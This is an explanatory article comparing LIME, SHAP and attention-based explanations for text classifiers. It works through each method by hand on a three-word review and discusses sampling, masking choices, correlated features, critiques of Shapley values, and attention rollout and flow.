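# LIME, SHAP and attention-based explanations compared

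## What the three methods explain

LIME, SHAP and attention-based explanations are three common ways to estimate how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. If a model rates a film review as favourable, for example, each method gives every word a number. People want these numbers because they cannot read a model's reasons directly from the model, and because high accuracy can hide a flaw. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the answer to be predicted. A model trained on those records could be accurate on them by relying on the ID number, which would not work for new patients. This problem would be hard to spot from the predictions alone, but the ID number would appear in a list of the inputs that mattered.

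The same paper introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies a formula from cooperative game theory to the same task. Attention weights, by contrast, are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, already computes as it produces its output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation and mentioned only in passing that its attention mechanism "could yield more interpretable models".

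### From a review to a verdict

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a label, or a score that determines the label. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. BERT, a transformer from Google that became a standard starting point for classifiers, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word several.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts an extra token that stands for no word, the classification token, in front of every text. Every token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, and each layer of the network updates that vector with information from the other tokens. After the last layer, a small output layer turns the classification token's vector, its only input, into a score for each label. A word such as "charming" can therefore affect the scores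 only through that vector, which is why *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) calls the classification token a summarizing token.

To build such a classifier, developers first train the network on a very large body of unlabelled text, then add the output layer and continue training on labelled examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a few thousand labelled examples are typically enough. These models are far smaller than today's chatbots, but *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) describes them as still in frequent use for classification, where they often match specialised large language models.

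### Scores for one output

An attribution score is a number that represents how important one part of the input is to one output. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" get positive scores because they support the prediction, and "no fatigue" gets a negative score because it counts against it. LIME and SHAP both produce signed scores like these. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot show whether a word supported the prediction or counted against it.

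All three methods explain a single output at a time. A large score for "dull" in one review doesn't show how the model handles the word in general. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature can be important to the model as a whole but irrelevant to a particular prediction, or the reverse. To help people judge the whole model, they propose showing explanations for a small, varied set of predictions. This gives a better view of the model than one example does, but it still covers only a sample of its predictions.

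A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, without changing the model. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a forest of decision trees as well as on a neural network. LIME is both post-hoc and model-agnostic. SHAP has a model-agnostic version and faster versions that exploit the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a linear model or a deep network. Attention weights exist only in models with an attention mechanism, and reading them requires access to the model's internals. Reading them from a trained model also fits the definition of post-hoc, but usage varies. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) reserve the term for methods such as LIME and contrast these with attention.

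The three methods answer different questions:

- **LIME:** which simple linear rule imitates the model near this input? The rule is the surrogate model, and LIME fits it to the model's outputs on perturbations, which are copies of the review with some words removed.
- **SHAP:** how should one divide the output among the words? The shares, together with a base value for an input about which nothing is known, add up to the output, and each share is a Shapley value, the word's average effect over all orders in which one could add the words.
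- **Attention weights:** how did the model mix information between tokens on its way to the output?

LIME and SHAP start from changes in the model's output. An attention weight measures a step inside the model, and inferring a word's importance from it requires a further argument, which researchers have disputed since 2019.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An attribution score is a claim about the model, and it can be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

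An explanation can be faithful to a model even if it seems implausible to a reader. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on single words to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. When they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are an absurd basis for recognising an atheist, but the explanation was probably faithful. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so a model trained on single words could hardly fail to use it. If another method had highlighted "God" and "church" for the same prediction, most readers would have accepted that explanation and come away with a false belief about the model.

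Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about the reasons large language models give for their own answers, which tend to read well whether or not they match the computation.

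Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. There is no settled way to measure this, since the model's decision process cannot be observed directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

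### Inside one attention head

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Each layer does this with several units called attention heads, which run in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. Roughly, the query of one token and the key of another determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes.

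To update the classification token, for example, the head computes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A large dot product means a close match. The head then divides each dot product by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because they suspected that very large dot products would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from.

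Next comes the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares with a sum of 1. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. Writing *q* for the query, *k* for a token's key and *v* for its value:

*g* = exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*)

attention weight = *g* / (sum of *g* over all tokens)

output of the head = sum over all tokens of (attention weight × *v*)

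The quantity *g* is the unnormalised attention score. The attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one token's information has in another token's update. Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one token's *g* lowers every other token's weight, even though nothing about those tokens has changed. The exponential is never zero, so every token that takes part gets some share, however small.

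The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so for one review it produces 144 sets of attention weights for the classification token alone. The heads often give the most weight to different parts of the text.

### A three-word review

A three-word review and a model with one attention head are enough to work through every method by hand. The words are "film", "dull" and "charming", each one token. To keep the arithmetic short, each word's *v* is a single number that already includes the effect of the output layer, so its sign shows which way the word shifts the verdict.

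| Word | Unnormalised attention score *g* | Value *v* |
|---|---|---|
| film | 5 | 0 |
| dull | 3 | −2 |
| charming | 2 | +6 |
| any masked word | 1 | 0 |

The output is the sum of *g* times *v*, divided by the sum of *g*. A positive output means a favourable review. With all three words in place the calculation is

(5 × 0 + 3 × (−2) + 2 × 6) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 6 / 10 = 0.6

and the model rates the review favourable. The attention weights are 0.5 for "film", 0.3 for "dull" and 0.2 for "charming".

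LIME and SHAP use the model's output when words are missing, which is why the table's last row is included. A transformer has no built-in way to represent a missing word, so the usual approach is to replace it with a neutral symbol, the mask token. In this model the mask token has a value of 0, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but its *g* of 1 still counts in the denominator. With the other two words masked, "dull" therefore gives −6 / 5 = −1.2 instead of −2.

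Each word can be present or masked, which makes eight possible inputs.

| Words present | Sum of *g* × *v* | Sum of *g* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| dull | −6 | 5 | −1.2 |
| charming | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| film, dull | −6 | 9 | −0.67 |
| film, charming | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| dull, charming | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| film, dull, charming | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |

A model-agnostic method can use only the first and last columns. Attention weights are computed from the *g* values without using *v*.

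"Film" has the largest attention weight and a value of zero, but it still changes the output by drawing weight away from the other words in the review. Its effect therefore depends on what those words are. Adding it to "charming" halves the output from 3 to 1.5, while adding it to "dull" raises the output from −1.2 to −0.67. The effects of "dull" and "charming" are not additive either. Alone they give −1.2 and 3, which sum to 1.8, but together they give 1. No fixed amount per word reproduces all eight outputs, so any method that reports one number per word can't account exactly for all of them.

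This teaching model has one layer and leaves out most of what a working transformer does. The closest published model is the classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, which also has a single layer and counts a text as positive when the output is above zero, but has several heads. They found that one layer performed very well on their sentiment task. A full transformer adds connections that carry each vector past the attention step unchanged, and further non-linear processing after it. In a model with more than one layer, the vector at the position of "charming" already contains information from "film" and "dull" from the second layer on, so a weight on that position no longer applies to that word alone.

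Treating the mask as perfectly neutral is also a simplification, because in a real model the mask token has its own key and value, which may not be neutral. The token appears often in BERT's pre-training, where the task is to predict hidden words, but Devlin and colleagues note that it does not appear in fine-tuning, when the model learns to classify.

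## How to compute LIME and SHAP explanations

LIME and the model-agnostic version of SHAP follow the same four steps.

1. Choose the units to score, usually words or tokens.
2. Create perturbations by removing different subsets of the units.
3. Run the model on each perturbation and record the output.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts those outputs from which units are present.

Lundberg and Lee write the surrogate as

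surrogate output = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂ + … + φ*ₘzₘ*

where *z* is 1 for a unit that is present and 0 for one that is missing. Each φ is a unit's attribution score, and φ₀ is a constant, the intercept. They showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all produce explanations of this form. The methods differ in how they choose the φs. Since a fixed amount per word usually can't reproduce every output, a method has to decide on which perturbations the surrogate may be wrong. LIME and SHAP make that decision differently.

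### LIME's sampling, weights and regression

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME so that it can use any simple surrogate and any measure of closeness to the original input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the specific choices made in the software for text. For a text with *d* distinct words, LIME creates each perturbation by picking a number *s* from 1 to *d*, each equally likely, then removing every occurrence of *s* distinct words chosen at random. It creates 5,000 perturbations by default.

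The surrogate only has to work near the original text, so LIME gives more weight to perturbations that keep most of the words. It measures closeness with the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. One vector has a 1 for every word in the original, and the other has a 0 wherever the perturbation lacks a word. The result depends only on the share of words missing:

distance = 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*)

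weight = exp(−distance² / (2 × width²))

The default width is 0.25, which the software sets as 25 because it multiplies the distance by 100. In a three-word text, the weights are 0.76 with one word missing, 0.24 with two missing and 0.0003 with all three missing.

LIME then fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises

sum of weight × (model output − surrogate output)² + λ × sum of squared coefficients

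with λ set to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau note that this penalty barely matters at the default settings, since the first term adds up 5,000 errors and the second only a few dozen coefficients. It would matter more with a small sample.

By default, LIME shows at most ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the words with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. According to the LIME documentation, the current software adds words one at a time when the user asks for six or fewer, and otherwise fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. A word can be missing from the explanation because it fell just below the cutoff.

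Most of the computing time goes to running the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a text classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 perturbed inputs, and about 10 minutes to explain one from a large image network.

Mardaoui and Garreau gave some mathematical support for the text version of LIME by proving that it gives large coefficients to the right words when the model is a simple decision tree. One of their test models returned 1 if a restaurant review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave high scores to those three words and scores near zero to the rest, and 100 repeated runs matched the theory well. For a linear model that uses normalised word frequencies, they found that LIME multiplies every word's true contribution by about 1.36. The factor is above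 1 because removing words makes the remaining ones count for more in such a model.

### LIME on the three-word review

For the review "film, dull, charming", LIME removes one word in a third of its perturbations, two words in another third, and all three in the rest. Each of the six partly masked reviews therefore makes up a ninth of the sample, while the fully masked review makes up a third. The software includes the intact review only once, as the first of the 5,000 rows.

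Suppose that LIME gives every perturbation equal weight, draws a very large number of them and applies no penalty. With three words, this sampling scheme happens to make the presence of one word uncorrelated with the presence of another. Each coefficient is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it, counting the fully masked review three times:

film: (0 − 0.67 + 1.5)/3 − (3 × 0 − 1.2 + 3 + 1)/6 = 0.28 − 0.47 = −0.19

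dull: (−1.2 − 0.67 + 1)/3 − (3 × 0 + 0 + 3 + 1.5)/6 = −0.29 − 0.75 = −1.04

charming: (3 + 1.5 + 1)/3 − (3 × 0 + 0 − 1.2 − 0.67)/6 = 1.83 + 0.31 = +2.14

The intercept is the average output over the whole sample minus a third of the sum of the coefficients, since each word is present a third of the time: 0.404 − 0.306 = 0.098. For the intact review the surrogate predicts

0.10 − 0.19 − 1.04 + 2.14 = 1.01

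but the model's output is 0.6. The surrogate is wrong by 0.41 about the one review it should explain. Nothing in LIME's regression forces the two numbers to match. The fit is a compromise over the perturbations, and most of those lack the competition between words that pulls the real output down. "Charming" gives 3 when it stands alone, and that case counts as much as any review with two words.

A common check on a surrogate is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In this example, R² is high (0.90) despite an error of 0.41. The LIME software reports both R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original text, and a user should compare that prediction with the model's own output. The documentation for ELI5, another explanation library, warns against trusting an explanation if the surrogate fits poorly. A good fit isn't sufficient, however, because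 a surrogate can fit the perturbed texts well and still be inaccurate on the original.

With LIME's default width, the weights are 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003, so the reviews with one missing word dominate the fit. The scores become −0.43 for "film", −1.09 for "dull" and +1.56 for "charming", with an intercept of 0.59. The surrogate now predicts 0.62, so the gap has almost closed, although R² has only moved from 0.90 to 0.91. The intercept accounts for nearly all of the output, and the three word scores almost cancel. LIME's scores are slopes that estimate how the output changes as words are added or removed near this review, not shares of the 0.6.

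### The Shapley value as an average over orders

SHAP divides the output into shares. Its formula comes from cooperative game theory, where it was developed to split a group's earnings fairly among members whose contributions depend on who else is there. If the words are added one at a time to the fully masked review, each word gets credit for the change in the output when it is added. That credit depends on the order, so a word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders (six orders for three words).

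| Order of adding the words | film | dull | charming |
|---|---|---|---|
| film, dull, charming | 0 | −0.67 | +1.27 |
| film, charming, dull | 0 | −0.90 | +1.50 |
| dull, film, charming | +0.53 | −1.20 | +1.27 |
| dull, charming, film | −0.40 | −1.20 | +2.20 |
| charming, film, dull | −1.50 | −0.90 | +3.00 |
| charming, dull, film | −0.40 | −2.00 | +3.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.29** | **−1.14** | **+2.04** |

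Every row adds up to 0.6, so the averages do too. The share for "film" is negative because the word draws attention weight away from "charming".

The usual formula groups the orders by *S*, the set of words already in place when the new word arrives. With |*S*| for the number of words in *S* and *M* for the number of words in the text,

φ = sum over *S* of |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [output with *S* and the word − output with *S*]

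The factorials count the orders in which exactly the words in *S* come first. For "film" the formula gives

1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.53 + 1/6 × (−1.5) + 1/3 × (−0.4) = −0.29

Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and the intercept to add up to the model's output for the original input. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes, provided the feature contributes at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whichever other features are present. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three in a surrogate of this linear form. LIME's prediction of 1.01 for an output of 0.6 violates local accuracy.

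Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, list the properties more commonly used in game theory. The shares add up to the total. Two players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and a player who never changes anything gets nothing. If two games are added together, the shares add as well. The same formula is the only one that satisfies all four properties.

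### How KernelSHAP turns LIME's regression into Shapley values

Computing the formula directly takes one model run for every subset of the words. That means 8 runs for three words, but about 34 billion for a review with 35. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every model. KernelSHAP is the approximation that Lundberg and Lee proposed for any kind of model. It keeps LIME's regression, drops the penalty and replaces LIME's weights with

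weight = (*M* − 1) / [*C*(*M*, *n*) × *n* × (*M* − *n*)]

where *n* is the number of words present and *C*(*M*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* words out of *M*. If no words or all the words are present, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate therefore has to match the model exactly on the fully masked text and on the original. In practice the software imposes these two matches as constraints and leaves the infinite weights out of the regression.

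KernelSHAP gives the highest weights to perturbations that show a word almost alone or the text almost complete, whereas LIME gives more weight to perturbations closer to the original. In a ten-word text, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a perturbation with nine words, the same 0.1 to one with a single word, and only 0.0014 to one with five. LIME's default weights for nine words and one word are 0.98 and 0.02.

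One can see why the weights work by comparing two words, *j* and *k*. Under the constraint on the total, the regression sets φ*ⱼ* − φ*ₖ* to a weighted average. For every set *S* that contains neither word, it takes the output with *S* and *j*, subtracts the output with *S* and *k*, and averages these differences using the regression's own weights for sets of that size. The Shapley formula, written out for the same two words, is also an average of these differences. Its weights are

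|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*M* − 1)!

If *n* = |*S*| + 1, KernelSHAP's weight is this expression times a constant, and the constant cancels in the average. The difference between any two words' scores then equals the difference between their Shapley values. Since the scores also have the same total as the Shapley values, each score equals its word's Shapley value.

For the review, the weight is 1/3 for each of the six partly masked inputs. "Film" minus "dull" is the average of 0 − (−1.2) = 1.2 without "charming" and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 with it, which is 0.85. "Charming" minus "dull" is the average of 4.2 and 2.17, which is 3.18. The three scores must add up to 0.6, so

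3 × dull + 0.85 + 3.18 = 0.6

which gives −1.14 for "dull", and from that −0.29 for "film" and +2.04 for "charming". LIME with equal weights finds the same differences between the words, because it also treats one-word and two-word inputs alike. Its scores are all higher by 0.106, and the whole disagreement in this case comes from the missing constraint. In longer texts the weights differ as well, and the pattern breaks up.

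KernelSHAP has to sample when a text has many words. The SHAP software defaults to 2,048 model runs plus two for every feature, or 2,118 for a 35-word review, and its documentation says that more runs reduce the variance. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page advises users to experiment with the number of runs to balance accuracy against running time. The R package kernelshap computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more.

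KernelSHAP users can't assess sampling error by checking that the scores add up to the output, because the method forces them to do so even when the individual scores are inaccurate.

### Versions for text and for neural networks

KernelSHAP ignores the structure of a text because it treats the words as an unordered set. The partition explainer in the SHAP software instead uses a hierarchy of features, such as words within phrases within sentences. It computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that averages only over the orders that keep each group of features together. If "film dull" forms a group in the review, this excludes the two of the six orders that put "charming" between the two words. The average over the remaining four gives −0.34 for "film", −1.19 for "dull" and +2.13 for "charming", and the sum is still 0.6.

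According to the SHAP documentation, the partition explainer is model-agnostic and, with a balanced hierarchy, computes its values exactly in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of features. It avoids sampling by computing a related value instead of the ordinary Shapley value. Its scores therefore aren't estimates of KernelSHAP's, and for the review the two methods' scores would differ however many runs either method made. For a linear model, the scores are the same.

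Other versions of SHAP use the model's internal structure. Tree SHAP does this for decision trees and Deep-SHAP for neural networks. Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a neutral reference input. Lundberg and Lee compute SHAP values for each small component of the network, where the calculation is easy, and pass the results backwards from the output to the input, much as training passes back errors. This is fast, but it uses a linear approximation to combine the components, so the result is not exact for a network whose parts interact strongly.

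Grad-SHAP also needs the model's internals because it uses gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. It computes the gradient at random points between a reference input and the real one, multiplies each gradient by the difference between the two inputs, and averages the results. For a language model, the input numbers are the entries of the tokens' vectors, so neither Grad-SHAP nor Deep-SHAP can explain a model that users can only query through a web service. When a study reports "SHAP" scores, readers need to know which of these algorithms produced them.

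### Settings that change the scores

The review shows how much the results can vary for the same model. For all scores in this table, we assume enough runs to make sampling error negligible.

| Method | film | dull | charming | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | −0.29 | −1.14 | +2.04 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Partition explainer, "film dull" as a group | −0.34 | −1.19 | +2.13 | 0 | 0.60 |
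| KernelSHAP, words deleted instead of masked | −0.71 | −1.96 | +3.27 | 0 | 0.60 |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.19 | −1.04 | +2.14 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| LIME, default width | −0.43 | −1.09 | +1.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The signs and ranking of the scores stay the same under every change, so the same word always ranks as most important. The sizes vary, and the score for "film" ranges from −0.19 to −0.71.

**Replacement for a missing word.** The largest change in the table comes from deleting words. Unlike a masked word, a deleted word draws no attention weight away from the others, so "charming" alone gives 6 instead of 3. (The table assumes that an empty review gives 0.)

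LIME deletes words by default, but its documentation recommends this only for classifiers that ignore word order, which rules out BERT. If deletion is turned off, LIME replaces the words with "UNKWORDZ", an invented word that is not necessarily neutral for a transformer. The LIME wrapper in ferret, a library for explaining transformers, has a masking option. Lopardo and colleagues used a token that stands for unknown words, and concluded from their analysis that the replacement should be chosen carefully. A word gets a LIME score near zero if its effect on the output is similar to the replacement's, so a badly chosen token can make an important word look unimportant.

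**Words or subwords.** LIME splits a text at spaces and punctuation, but a transformer's tokenizer may split a rare word into several tokens. SHAP's text tools can use the model's tokenizer and score each token. The sum of these scores may differ from the score the whole word would get as one unit. In the review, "film" and "dull" have Shapley values that sum to −1.44, but as a single unit they would get −1.53. Lopardo and colleagues leave the mismatch between LIME's words and the model's tokens to future work. Interpreto, another library for language models, lets the user choose tokens, words or sentences, with words as the default.

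Interpreto also drops each unit with a fixed probability, 0.5 by default, whereas the original LIME first picks at random how many words to remove. With equal weights, this difference alone would change the score for "film" from −0.19 to −0.34, though both results are called LIME. Interpreto also uses the model's raw score by default, while the LIME software takes probabilities. A change that greatly shifts a raw score may barely shift a probability that is already close to 1.

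Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's kernel width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, so the width determined whether the word appeared to count against the prediction or support it. Using more perturbations would not remove the disagreement, because each sign is correct for its own width. Users can compute the scores at several widths and distrust any word whose sign changes.

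**Number of perturbations.** Two runs of LIME on the same text give different scores because they draw different perturbations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant perturbations get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputed this and treated the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

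The noise shrinks as the number of perturbations grows. For the review, with equal weights, the score for "film" would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.08 at 100 perturbations, which is Interpreto's default, and about 0.01 at 5,000. The score is −0.19, so the noise is substantial at 100 perturbations and minor at 5,000. This review is an easy case because it has only three words, so 100 perturbations cover each possible input many times. In a 35-word review, 5,000 perturbations cover less than a millionth of the possible inputs.

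Theory offers little help in choosing the number of perturbations. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores converge as the sample grows, but their proof requires a sample size that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and contains the factor exp(10 / width²), which has 70 digits at the default width. Their experiments gave good results with 5,000 perturbations, so the bound is far too pessimistic to use in practice.

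A practical way to test whether the sample is large enough is to repeat the explanation with different random seeds and look at the spread of each word's score. Fixing the seed makes every run identical but doesn't reduce the sampling error. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size, for two decision trees, and plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than an older sampling method to reach accurate Shapley values, while LIME's scores could differ significantly from those values. A narrow spread shows that the sample was large enough for the method, but not that the method's settings were sensible.

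### Correlated features

When two features are correlated, removing one while keeping the other produces an input that the model would rarely receive. For example, "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, and income is correlated with postcode among loan applicants. SHAP has two ways to define the model's output when a feature is missing, and they give different scores when features are correlated.

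Observational SHAP handles a missing feature by averaging the model's output over the cases in the data that share the known features' values. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing feature from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values observationally, but their algorithms assume that the features are independent, in which case the two definitions are equal. When the features are correlated, KernelSHAP computes the interventional version. Masking a word replaces the average with a single neutral value.

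Suppose a credit model uses only income in pounds, and the data also contain the same income in dollars. An applicant's high income raises the score by 10 points. Interventional SHAP gives 10 points to the column in pounds and none to the column in dollars. Observational SHAP gives 5 to each, because either column alone reveals the applicant's income.

*general usage*, the guide to an R package for Shapley values, describes an extension of KernelSHAP by Aas and colleagues that handles dependent features, and says it comes closer to the "true Shapley values". That is correct if the observational definition is the true one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice of definition depends on the application. Someone who wants to know what the credit model computes should prefer the scores 10 and 0, since the program never uses the column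 in dollars. A biologist who trains a model to learn which genes are associated with a disease may prefer scores that reflect the relationships in the data.

The partition explainer partly solves this problem. If the hierarchy puts the two income columns in one group, the group gets the same total credit as a single combined feature would. That total doesn't depend on the model's output when the method changes one column without the other, even though the two always agree in the data. The split of credit within the group still does depend on it, and the user has to supply a sensible grouping.

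### Whether a fair division answers the user's question

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, object to using Shapley values to explain models at all. They argue that both ways of handling correlated features have problems, since the observational version can credit a feature that the model ignores and the interventional version relies on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. They also argue that the mathematical properties of Shapley values don't make them useful to people. People who ask for an explanation often want to know why they got this result instead of another, or what they could change to get a better one. A Shapley value is an average over many hypothetical groups of features and may not answer either question.

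A test case from Lundberg and Lee's own paper shows how badly the answer can miss. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom's Shapley value is

1/2 × (5 − 0) + 1/2 × (2 − 5) = +1

The two shares add up to 2, as they should. Curing the cough raises the score from 2 to 5, although a reader would naturally conclude from the shares that it lowers the score by about 1.

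Lundberg and Lee used this case for the opposite purpose. They asked 30 people to divide the credit for the score of 2 between the two symptoms, and 52 others to divide a profit among three men. The most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of a fair division in small, fully described examples. But Lundberg and Lee told participants to divide the credit, so the study did not test the point in dispute, which is whether a division is what people would have wanted to know.

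A better reply is that SHAP lets the user choose the comparison. Shapley values explain the difference between the output and a base value, which depends on the background data the user picks. A rejected loan applicant can compare herself with applicants whom the bank accepted, and the scores then divide up the gap between her result and theirs. This largely answers the question "why this result instead of that one?" Defenders can also say that no single number per feature could describe the sickness score, because the effect of a cough depends on the fever, so the mistake is to ask for one number. That is true, but it applies to nearly every interesting model, and SHAP still gives its users one number per feature.

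The objection is strongest for questions about change, which can usually be answered with less computation. To find out how "dull" affects the actual review, one can mask the word and run the model once. The output rises from 0.6 to 1.5, a change of 0.9. The Shapley value of −1.14 differs because it also averages in the word's effect on versions of the review with other words masked.

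## How to turn attention weights into word scores

LIME and SHAP return one number per word, but a transformer has far more attention weights than words. If a review has 35 words and each is one token, BERT adds a classification token and a separator token, so each head has a 37-by-37 matrix of weights. The 144 heads have about 197,000 weights in total. Getting 35 scores from these requires choosing which row of each matrix to read, how to combine the heads and how to combine the layers. Some methods also use value vectors or gradients. Studies often call all of these methods "attention-based", although different methods can rank the same words in opposite orders.

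### Choosing a row and combining the heads

Each row of an attention matrix belongs to the token that the head is updating, and lists the share that every token contributes to the update. For a classifier, the usual choice is the classification token's row, because the output layer uses only that token's vector. A generative model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so its scores come from the last token's row. These scores explain only the next token, so a ten-token answer needs ten sets. Translation models often have a separate decoder that generates the output. For these models, *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) traces attention from the decoder's layers back to the words in the source sentence.

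Two common ways to combine the heads, according to Lopardo and colleagues, are to average their weights or to take each token's maximum. These can rank words differently. Suppose that one of 12 heads gives "dull" a weight of 0.9 and "film" 0.1, while the other 11 give "dull" 0 and "film" 0.3. The average is higher for "film" (0.28 against 0.08) because every head gives it some weight, but the maximum is higher for "dull" (0.9 against 0.3) because one head gives it a large weight. Neither method accounts for how much each head affects the output.

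If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the simplest way to score the word is to add up the weights of its pieces, since each weight is a share of the same total.

### Rollout and flow across layers

The quickest method averages the classification token's row over the heads in the last layer only, but by that layer each vector mixes information from several words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". It was right 96% of the time, so it had learned to distinguish the relevant noun from the others, but its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

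Their first remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input:

1. Average the attention matrices of each layer over the heads. Call the result *W*.
2. Average *W* with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: *A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*.
3. Multiply the matrices, with the last layer on the left: rollout = *A*ₗₐₛₜ × … × *A*₂ × *A*₁.
4. Read the row of the classification token.

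The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which bypasses the attention step. The product in step 3 multiplies the weights along each path from the top of the network to an input token, then adds up the results for all the paths.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to show the calculation. In layer 1, the rows of *W* are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and in layer 2 they are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). Averaging with the identity gives

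layer 1: (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9)

layer 2: (0.75, 0.25) and (0.05, 0.95)

The first token's rollout takes 0.75 of the first row of layer 1 and 0.25 of the second:

0.75 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.625, 0.375)

The last layer alone gives (0.5, 0.5), so rollout turns a tie into a clear preference for the first token. That preference comes from the identity matrix. Multiplying the original matrices without it gives (0.4, 0.6), which favors the second token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the rollout formula without the identity, so two studies that both report "rollout" may not have computed the same thing.

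Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Their true shares depend on the lengths of the two vectors, which rollout does not use.

Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's second method, uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the top of the network, so a path counts for its narrowest pipe instead of the product of its weights. For the first token in the example, the scores are

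first input token: min(0.75, 0.8) + min(0.25, 0.1) = 0.85

second input token: min(0.75, 0.2) + min(0.25, 0.9) = 0.45

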